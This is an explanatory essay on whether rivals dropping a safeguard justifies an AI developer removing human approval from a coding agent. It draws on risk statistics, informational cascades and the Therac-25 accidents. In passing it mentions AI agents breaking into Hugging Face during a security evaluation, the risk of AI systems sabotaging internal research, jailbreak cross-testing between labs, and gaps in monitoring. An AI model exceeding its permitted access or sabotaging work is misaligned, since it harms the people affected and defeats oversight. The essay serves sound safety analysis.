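# Whether Industry Practice Justifies Dropping a Safety Measure in AI Development

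## The claim and the terms it uses

AI companies sometimes want to remove a limit or check they have placed on their systems, and a common reason is that other companies have already done so. This is an industry-practice argument, the claim that a developer may drop a safety measure because comparable organisations operate without it.

An invented case shows how the argument arises. A developer sells an AI coding agent, a program that carries out tasks described in ordinary language by writing files and running commands on a computer. Before the agent runs a risky command, such as one that deletes files or sends data over the network, it waits for a human to approve. Customers complain about the interruptions. Four rival developers have dropped the approval step, and the developer wants to drop it too. It expects 50 million agent sessions a year, so a mishap that occurs in one session in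 a million would happen about 50 times a year.

### Safeguards and the documents around them

The approval step is a safeguard, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Safeguards can be technical, such as a filter on a model's outputs, or procedural, such as human approval or a test before release. They also include measures that only limit or detect harm.

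Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The agent's commands might also run in a sandbox, a software boundary that restricts which files and network connections they can reach, so that a bad command that slips past a tired user still does little damage. Engineers use the term defence in depth for arranging several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a technique that fails one time in a hundred. If a second technique has the same failure rate and the two fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. Removing one of them then makes harm a hundred times more likely, even though the other works as well as before. These figures depend on the failures being independent, and real safeguards often share weaknesses.

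A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve developers with such a policy. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. These policies mostly concern severe dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A policy may not mention an approval prompt in a coding tool, in which case the developer could remove the prompt without breaking any published commitment.

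A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers of aviation, medical-device and defence software must produce safety cases and bear the burden of proof. A safety case for the coding agent would have to show that it is acceptably safe, with its particular tools and customers, when no human approves its commands. A list of rivals that don't require human approval would be at most one piece of evidence in that safety case.

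### Four arguments in one sentence

"Everyone else has dropped it" can express four different arguments, and different facts would make each of them true.

Most people who use the sentence probably mean it as evidence. They reason that four companies run their agents without human approval and nothing terrible has happened, so the safeguard is unnecessary. This evidential argument works only if the four companies really do run without the approval step, and have done so over enough sessions for the harm to have shown up. Someone must also have been able to notice the harm and report it. And the rivals' agents must resemble the developer's own in what they can do and in the other safeguards around them. The relevant evidence is operating experience, which is the record of a system in real use, including its failures and near misses. It has to be weighed against exposure, which is the amount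 of use over which harm could have occurred.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's own coding agent, reports a direct test of the safeguard. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence that human approval catches fewer dangerous commands than one would hope. The study doesn't show how often a real agent proposes such commands, because the experimenters planted them all. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than an engineer has when working on a live database.

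The marginal argument is that the developer's safeguard no longer reduces total risk because its rivals have already brought the danger into the world. It depends on the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, whatever other systems exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, here a world in which four rival agents without approval are already on sale. The two can differ greatly, as a commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* showed with a deliberately grim model. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28%, compared with 86.4% if there are only two developers. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore under three percentage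 points, even though its project is still a terrible idea.

The marginal argument holds only for harm that would happen anyway. That is sometimes plausible for deliberate misuse, because an attacker refused by one product can turn to another. It is much less plausible for accidents. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that accident risks are likely to grow with the number of users. If the agent deletes a customer's files, a rival's agent would not otherwise have deleted them, and most of what can go wrong in 50 million coding sessions is an accident of this kind. Testing the argument requires comparing rival systems' capabilities and safeguards, and some evidence of whether misusers would switch. Such evidence is scarce. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favours marginal comparisons but notes that most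 current evaluations do not systematically measure models against the baselines these comparisons require. Some developers have nevertheless included the marginal argument, with conditions, in their safety frameworks, as OpenAI did in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Lawyers may read the same sentence as a claim about duty. The standard-of-care argument is that nobody can require this developer to use the safeguard, because it behaves as others in its position do. This is true only if the court, regulator or contracting customer judging the developer measures conduct by what peers do. Statutes, regulators' guidance, contracts and the developer's own published promises are much more relevant to that question than accident statistics.

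A common practice is not always an accepted standard. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reserves the term "good practice" for standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law. An industry's established habits, even unwritten ones, can qualify, but only once HSE is satisfied with how they control the risk. HSE does not normally accept less protection than good practice would give, and it may ask for more where one event could harm many people. Under a similar rule, the fact that four rivals do the same thing would not be enough to justify dropping a safety measure. Even if the standard-of-care argument succeeded, it would determine who is responsible for the harm but would not make the harm less likely.

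The competitive argument is that the developer cannot afford to be the only one keeping the safeguard. This holds only if the approval step costs enough in sales or lost work to threaten the business, and no cheaper safeguard can do the same job. The evidence here is usage and sales figures, and the cost looks real. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the company's agent works nine times longer between interruptions now that an automated check has replaced human approval as the default. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, stops for a human roughly 200 times less often under a similar arrangement. Because both companies kept a check, these figures reflect the cost of asking a human, not the cost of having any check at all. Williams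 and colleagues also list commercial gains from stricter safeguards: customers' trust, a head start on regulation and some protection for the company's reputation after an incident.

The competitive argument is about the burden a safeguard imposes, and a developer can make it while believing the safeguard works. If every developer acts on it in turn, the result is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a race to the bottom, in which competition drives each of them to reduce precautions step by step. Friction also affects safety, because annoyed users switch safeguards off themselves. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding agent started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. From figures like these, a developer learns something about how much protection the approval step gives in practice, as well as the burden it imposes.

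A developer cannot simply combine all four arguments, because some of them conflict. The evidential argument works only if the rivals' agents are safe without approval, whereas the marginal argument matters only if they are dangerous. If the four rivals dropped the step because they could not afford it, their decisions are evidence about its cost and only weak evidence about safety. A developer that wants to follow them should decide which argument it is making and then look for the facts that argument depends on.

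### Dropping, replacing, narrowing and never adopting

The word "dropped" needs the same care, because a measure may have been replaced rather than removed. Several coding agents now interrupt their users much less than they did, but an AI model reviews at least some of the actions that would otherwise have waited for a human. Anthropic made its automated check the default on several plans in August 2026, and OpenAI offers one in Codex. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) announced another for Amazon's coding agent, off by default. Cursor's documentation, *Run Modes*, recommends a comparable mode for most people. Someone who looked only at the number of prompts might record these four replacements as removals.

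A rival's good record after replacing human approval is a poor guide to what happens when a developer drops it without a replacement. Suppose one session in 100,000 contains a dangerous command (an invented figure), so the developer's 50 million sessions contain 500. If human approval works as badly as it did in Anthropic's test, users stop 68 and let 432 through. If the developer drops approval and puts nothing in its place, all 500 go through. If it installs a check that blocks 89% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its own automated check on the same commands, 55 go through.

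A replacement can also fail in ways that the original did not. An automated reviewer with a blind spot has it in every session, whereas what inattentive users miss varies from day to day. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, trusts a sandbox with fixed rules on files and network connections much more than an AI model's judgement of each command. A sandbox and a reviewer can be used together. Giri and Raina note that their reviewer does not limit what a command can reach once it runs, and they offer a sandbox as a separate layer.

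Narrowing a safeguard means keeping it for fewer cases. Vorwerck describes one engineer who lets the automated check handle ordinary work but verifies each step by hand when the agent touches production infrastructure, and another who does not let the check approve messages to other people. Anthropic itself still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Narrowing can be harder to see in a policy document. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares earlier and later wordings. One threshold originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, but the later text covers only a model that "has been used" that way. The threshold is still in the document, but a model with the ability no longer crosses it until someone has used that ability.

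Finally, some of the four rivals may never have had an approval step. Their experience can still show that an agent can operate without one. But they never decided to remove one, so they offer no reasoning for doing so, and they may have designed the rest of the product to work without it, for instance by confining the agent to an isolated machine from the start.

### What a removal has to answer

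The developer in the example presumably had a reason for adopting the step. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic introduced an automated check and described the existing arrangement, in which a human approved every file change and shell command, as "purposefully conservative". It also warned that skipping permission checks can have destructive results and that nobody should do it outside isolated environments. A company that has held such a view must explain what has changed. Perhaps the agent has improved, another safeguard now covers the same danger, or the original worry was mistaken. These are claims about the developer's own system, and the conduct of four rivals does not establish any of them.

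American administrative law distinguishes between dropping a safeguard and never adopting one. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the federal car-safety agency's decision to revoke a requirement for passive restraints, devices such as airbags that protect people in a crash without any action on their part. The car makers' association wanted the Court to treat the revocation like a refusal to make a rule in the first place. The Court disagreed, holding that an agency that rescinds a rule must give a reasoned analysis for the change, beyond what may be required when it does not act. It found that the agency had not given an adequate basis for its decision and told it to consider the matter further, or else to keep the standard or amend it in line with its own analysis. The ruling binds government agencies, not software companies, and it rests partly on the wording of one statute. But the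 reasoning also applies to a company that drops a safety measure, because the earlier conclusion that the measure was needed stands until someone answers it.

British inspectors of major hazards worked from a similar presumption. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note to inspectors that the regulator has since withdrawn, describes relaxing a control measure as "exceptional". Its two examples of a good reason are both facts about the hazard: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk.

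Removing a safeguard can also leave a developer in a weaker position in court than a rival that never had it. Williams and colleagues argue that a company which recognises a risk, acts on it and later weakens its protection because of a competitor will find it hard to call the risk unforeseeable. This could penalise caution and make developers hesitate to adopt safeguards they cannot easily remove, but a developer need only answer its original reason for the safeguard to justify removing it. If it introduced approval because it had no idea how its agent would behave, enough data on that behaviour may suffice. If it introduced approval after watching the agent delete a customer's database, it has to show that the agent no longer does such things, or that something else now stops it.

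## Finding out what other developers removed, and why

The developer of the coding agent believes that four rivals have dropped human approval. Before offering that as evidence, it should check whether each rival had the safeguard, whether the rival removed it, what replaced it, which models and users the change covers, what analysis supported the change, and whether the rival has since reversed it. Checking in this order saves work, because the developer can skip the remaining questions for any rival that never had the safeguard or never removed it.

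### Checking one rival

For a product feature, the company's own documentation and announcements answer most of the questions. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* confirms that human approval was the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, and gives users' fading attention as the reason for building an alternative.

Anthropic did not remove people entirely. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking a human. Anthropic also introduced the check in stages, first as a research preview on its Team plan in March 2026 and then for all users in July. In August Anthropic made it the default on four plans, but Enterprise administrators still had to make it the default themselves. A developer that sells mainly to large companies would therefore have found in August that the Anthropic customers most like its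 own still had human approval by default. Anthropic planned to widen the new default within a month, so any record of what a rival does needs a date.

For safeguards against severe dangers, the first documents to check are the rival's safety framework and its changelog. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and recording what changed. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with AI rules in California and the European Union, OpenAI promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. But a company writes its own changelog and decides what counts as material. *Silent Revision* found changes that developers had not disclosed, so comparing the old and new texts directly is safer. Even then, a framework describes what a company has committed to do, and its systems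 may work differently on a given day.

System cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards at release, are closer to actual practice, but their coverage is uneven. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI publishes information about safeguards when a model passes the "High" capability threshold, and it may redact or summarise that information to protect intellectual property or safety. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

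The analysis behind a change is the hardest thing to find. Anthropic's policy requires risk reports that explain how a model's capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, which is roughly what an outsider needs. The public versions contain redactions, and since July 2026 the company has had to disclose, in general terms, when it makes them. When a report goes to external review, outsiders may still learn whether the reviewers found the reasoning convincing, because the reviewers see nearly all of the report and comment on it publicly. Their comments also cover whether any redactions matter to their disagreements with the company.

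Incident disclosures can show that all these documents were too favorable, but they come only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed that the company had not monitored its models' reasoning in every run in which they used tools, and had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest.

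OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools, for models at or above a set capability level. For its Astra model, it required monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and let them resume one by one under tighter controls. If a competitor had somehow learned of the monitoring gap in June and copied it, by late August it would have been following a practice that OpenAI had abandoned.

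This case also shows why the stage of development matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release, so the claim "OpenAI doesn't require this" could be true of only one stage.

### Judging a rival's system from outside

Even after confirming that a rival removed a safety measure, a developer can conclude little until it knows what the rival's system can do and what else protects that system's users. According to Williams and colleagues, a company would have to assess the rival's capabilities first, then the rival's safeguards, and only then how lowering its own safeguards would affect total risk.

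Companies find it hard to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely reached the capability level that required them. For a rival's model, a company usually has to rely on system cards, research papers and press releases. These can be incomplete or exaggerated, or use different tests from its own, so the company risks overestimating what the rival's model can do.

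With safeguards, the company risks the opposite error of underestimating what the rival has in place. Rivals keep some measures secret for competitive or security reasons. A model's behavior does not reveal everything its developer did before release, and two quite different techniques may protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't measure anyone else's.

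For the coding agent, both mistakes lead the developer to the same wrong conclusion. The rivals' agents may be less capable than the developer thinks, or an unadvertised filter may block their most destructive commands. Either would partly explain the rivals' good record, but the developer would take the whole record as evidence that human approval is unnecessary.

The policies of two leading developers reflect this difficulty. OpenAI says that it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards before it adjusts its own safeguards. Yet when its safety advisers assess the risk that other companies' models already pose, they rely on public evidence about those companies' safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply, and will have to use its best judgement.

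Testing a rival's model directly could fill part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which used an automated auditor to hold long simulated conversations with each model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI (2025) found that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, worked more often on Claude models than on o3 and o4-mini. It also found that the Claude models did well at keeping to their developers' instructions when users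 tried to override them.

The tests found weaknesses in both companies' models but were much less informative about safeguards, because both companies had relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run. They also tested the models through the interface for software developers, not in ChatGPT or Claude Code. Bowman and colleagues say that safeguards outside the model, which they did not test, may block much of the misuse they observed. Finding out whether a rival's agent is safe without human approval requires testing the finished product with all its safeguards on.

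The comparisons were also rough. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its tools worked poorly with that model, and it could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI reused attacks its testers had developed against its own models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. Both companies declined to draw precise comparisons. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out in late August. Still, OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run. Rivals could probably repeat the exercise on specific safeguards if they agreed to, although competition law may limit what they can share.

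### The reasons behind two changes

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets requirements for protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft. The standard had already excluded theft by the most sophisticated insiders working under a government's influence. The change extended this exclusion to all insiders compromised by a state and to sophisticated insiders generally.

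The changelog in Anthropic's policy gives reasons based on two of the company's threat models, which describe how harm could happen. The first covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The danger was that many people would get a model without its protections, and a jailbreak that works on everything was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so defending against them would not change the risk much. The second covers AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic feared that a system would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

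This is a proper argument about a particular risk, and another developer could test it against its own situation. It depends on jailbreaks being the easier route, so it weakens as defences against jailbreaks improve. It is also less convincing for a model that is valuable mainly to one well-funded government, which needs only a single stolen copy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections eight days later, which doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but an outsider would want to know whether the company could have met the earlier standard. The changelog entry also doesn't list any security control that Anthropic switched off, so a rival that cited it as a precedent for dropping a particular control would be guessing.

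The 2026 policy covers insiders again, but at a higher level of AI capability. For AI systems that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to withstand even malicious employees with full access, though it does not commit to meeting that recommendation unilaterally.

Outsiders have less information about why OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. The first version of its Preparedness Framework included a model's power to persuade people. In April 2025 the company adopted five criteria for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one.

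OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion risk before releasing its models. Instead, it prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views, restricted their use in campaigns and lobbying, and continued to look for misuse after release. Goldman and Kahn found that experts disagreed about the change. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable because testing for persuasion before release is difficult. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming. The disagreement is partly about what the safeguard was for. Monitoring after release can catch an organised influence campaign, but it can't detect a new model's risks before people start using it.

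Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed persuasion again, this time in a framework written for regulators. "Harmful manipulation", including its use for election interference, is one of the framework's four risk categories. OpenAI most likely included it for legal reasons, since the document exists to satisfy California's law and the EU's code of practice. The threshold for severe harm is also far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not yet for manipulation, which it still thinks monitoring after release may handle best. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. A developer that had read only the 2025 text would report that OpenAI dropped persuasion, and one that had read only the 2026 text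 would report that OpenAI covers it, even though OpenAI has not restored the estimate of harm before release.

### Whether the rivals decided independently

Even if all four removals pass these checks, they may amount to less than four pieces of evidence, because the rivals may have been watching each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to follow them regardless of his or her own information.

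In their simplest model, people decide one after another, and each can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Suppose each developer starts out thinking that keeping and dropping the approval step are equally likely to be right, then runs a private test that gives the right answer 75% of the time. The first developer follows its test. If the second developer's test favors the other option, the evidence is balanced and the second developer tosses a coin. If both have dropped the step, the third drops it too, even when its own test favors keeping it, because two decisions outweigh one test. The fourth can work out that the third would have dropped the step regardless, so it learns nothing from that decision. It and every later developer therefore face the same choice as the third and also drop the step, whatever their own tests favor.

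With tests of this quality, a long line of developers settles on the right answer about 81% of the time, barely better than the 75% a single developer would manage by trusting its own test. Adding more developers to the line would not change this much. If the developers could see one another's test results, the errors would tend to cancel out as results accumulated.

The paper's medical example is tonsillectomy. Doctors performed it almost routinely on millions of children without controlled studies to support it, and most of the operations were unnecessary. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone found was differing medical opinion. The evidence fits a cascade, though other causes of conformity could produce a similar pattern.

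AI developers read one another's policies. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI used those criteria to drop persuasion from the risks it tracks. Treating OpenAI's and Meta's choices of which risks to track as two separate judgements would therefore count some of the reasoning twice.

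If a developer deciding on its own evidence is twice as likely to drop human approval when it is unnecessary as when it is needed, each independent removal doubles the odds that it is unnecessary. Even odds become two to one after the first removal. A removal that merely copies another adds no evidence, and neither does one made purely to save money, because the developer would have made it whether or not approval was needed.

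| What the developer finds | Odds that the step is unnecessary | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals each decided on their own evidence | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One decided on its own evidence and three copied it | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| All four acted on cost alone | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Four decided independently to drop it, and three others to keep it | about 3 to 1 | 75% |

The last row shows why the rivals that kept the safeguard should be counted too. If a developer drops the safeguard 60% of the time when it is unnecessary and 30% of the time when it is needed, it keeps the safeguard 40% and 70% of the time. Each decision to keep it therefore multiplies the odds that it is unnecessary by four-sevenths. All these inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But the gap between 94% and 67% comes entirely from whether the rivals copied each other, which can't be learned from a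 list of their names.

The developer can look for signs of copying. Removals probably share a source if they follow one another within weeks or if the developers justify them by citing industry practice. A rival's decision is more informative when the rival publishes its own data, because others can then judge the evidence as well as the decision. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, making ten test results public over a thousand decisions raises the chance of settling on the right answer from 81% to 98%. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is a public result of this sort, and it counts as one piece of evidence however many rivals cite it.

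## How much a clean record elsewhere proves

Suppose the four rivals pass these checks. Each removed human approval on its own evidence and put nothing in its place, and together they have run two million agent sessions without a serious incident. That record limits how large the risk is likely to be, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

### The rule of three

The usual way to find that limit is to ask which failure rates would have made a clean record unlikely. If each session independently has a probability p of a serious incident, the probability that n sessions all pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so after n sessions without a serious incident, the upper limit on p is about 3/n at 95% confidence.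 This is called the rule of three.

For two million sessions, the upper limit is 1.5 serious incidents per million. At that rate, the 50 million sessions the developer expects each year could produce up to 75 serious incidents.

The figure of 75 is an upper limit rather than a forecast. If the true rate were one incident per 100 million sessions, the rivals would have had a 98% chance of a clean record, and the developer could expect one incident every two years. If the true rate were one per two million, the rivals would still have had a 37% chance of a clean record, and the developer could expect 25 incidents a year. The developer cannot tell from the rivals' record which rate is closer to the truth.

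The limit also depends on how much confidence the developer wants. It is 75 incidents a year at 95% confidence, 115 at 99% and 17 at 50%. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. A single incident among the two million sessions would raise the 95% limit to about 119 a year.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, told surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. The rule can also be used in reverse to work out how many clean sessions a claim needs. If the developer would accept no more than five serious incidents a year, or one per ten million sessions, it needs 30 million clean sessions, which is 15 times as many as the rivals have.

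### Unreported harm and safeguards the rivals kept

The calculation so far assumes that every serious incident becomes public. If only half do, the two million sessions show that the rate of disclosed incidents is at most 1.5 per million, and the rate of all incidents could be as high as 3 per million.

It also assumes that the rivals' agents had as much opportunity to cause harm as the developer's would. Suppose the rivals run every command in a sandbox that prevents 90% of incidents, and the developer has no sandbox. The same agent would then cause ten times as many incidents at the developer, so the limit rises tenfold.

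| What lies behind the rivals' clean record | Highest rate at 95% confidence, per million sessions | Incidents a year at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents disclosed, same safeguards | 1.5 | 75 |
| Half of incidents disclosed | 3 | 150 |
| A sandbox that stops 90% of harm, which the developer lacks | 15 | 750 |
| Both | 30 | 1,500 |

The developer will rarely know either factor well. If a sandbox stops 99% of harm rather than 90%, the limit would rise another tenfold, and the rivals may never have measured which figure is right.

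A third correction is needed because the formula treats each session as a separate trial. Suppose the two million sessions came from 1,000 customers, and the agent is dangerous only with certain permission settings, which customers rarely change. Each customer's sessions then test the same settings over and over, so the rivals have tested only 1,000 set-ups. As many as three in every 1,000 customers could have a dangerous set-up.

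### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government records to reconstruct a series of radiation accidents in which unreported harm and a hidden safeguard both played a part. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state, and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, including routines reused from the Therac-20. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25.

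A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its radiation machine over two years before the first serious accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an accident are consistent with a risk as high as one in 167 patients. On 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron beam, and quickly corrected it. If an operator made this correction within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the change and leave the machine with settings from two modes. The patient's doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but he may have received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened to another patient, who died on 1 May.

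The fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice. Her first months on the machine were therefore a poor test for the fault, but they counted toward the clean record as much as later months did.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but nobody had noticed because its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, investigated why his centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error. The error caused no injuries on the Therac-20, but a count of blown fuses would have revealed it. A developer relying on its rivals' records should ask for a similar count, such as how often a sandbox blocked something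 the agent tried to do.

Restoring the old hardware would have protected patients from more than this one error. The last of the six accidents, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a check on the position of the equipment that shapes the beam. The eventual repairs included hardware interlocks independent of the software, because the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not convinced that AECL had found every error.

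Poor reporting also made the machine's record look better than it was. When the Yakima hospital asked about an earlier injury, AECL replied in February 1986 that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer. The Yakima staff had no way of knowing this and recorded the injury as "cause unknown". The physicist at Tyler said AECL gave him a similar answer after the first accident there.

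Hospitals had no legal duty to report such injuries at the time. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the U.S. government's audit office that found the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If the public learned of only 1% of serious incidents with coding agents, the limit in the example would be 7,500 a year, not 75. The true share could be much higher or lower. A customer who restores a deleted database from a backup may never tell anyone outside the company.

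Leveson and Turner also warn against assuming that software is safe in a new product because people have used it heavily in an old one. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL nonetheless used the software's history in its later analysis to justify giving every kind of software failure the same rate of one per 10,000 hours. A single average could not distinguish failures that would only interrupt a treatment from those that would kill someone.

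### What operation alone can establish

Computer scientists worked out the limits of this kind of evidence when software began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that someone with no prior opinion about a system, after watching it run for a time without failure, should give it an even chance of running that long again before it fails. More generally, after n clean sessions, that person should put the chance that the next m will also be clean at n/(n + m).

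Even if the developer could count its rivals' sessions as its own, it could give itself only a 50% chance of getting through its next two million sessions safely, and it will run that many in about 15 days. Its chance of a full year without a serious incident would be 2/(2 + 50), or about 4%. These odds would improve if the developer had good reasons, apart from the clean record, to think the agent is safe.

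Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to the success of a method across different products. If all n applications so far have succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If four rivals have all removed approval safely, the chance that the next company will do so is five in six. A one in six chance of a bad outcome is high for a product with 50 million sessions a year. The formula also assumes that all five companies started with the same chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was optimistic for software, since nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two systems are.

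For the most demanding uses, the necessary testing time is impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a typical aviation requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

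The errors that cause frequent failures come to light first. Those that remain are rare, so each takes longer to find and its removal improves the program less. This weakens the argument, which developers sometimes make, that the trend matters more than the total because they fix each problem as it appears. Butler and Finelli tested that argument on data from an experiment in which programmers had removed errors from a program one by one. The failure rate fell quickly, from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But if the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last of these errors would take about 340,000 years.

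Kalra and Paddock made the corresponding calculation for driverless cars. About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the same rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Once deaths occur, the company needs a more precise estimate of their rate. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need some 400 years to drive. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million clean miles could support a claim about them. Experience is a better guide to frequent, moderate harm than to rare catastrophes, which is one reason a permit for driverless cars and an approved engine-failure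 rate in aviation require more evidence than a short clean record.

Coding agents accumulate experience much faster than cars. At 50 million sessions a year, the developer would reach 30 million in about seven months. It could also run many simulated sessions before changing anything for its customers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt then is whether the test would recognise a failure if one occurred. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove about software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

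### When past use counts as proof

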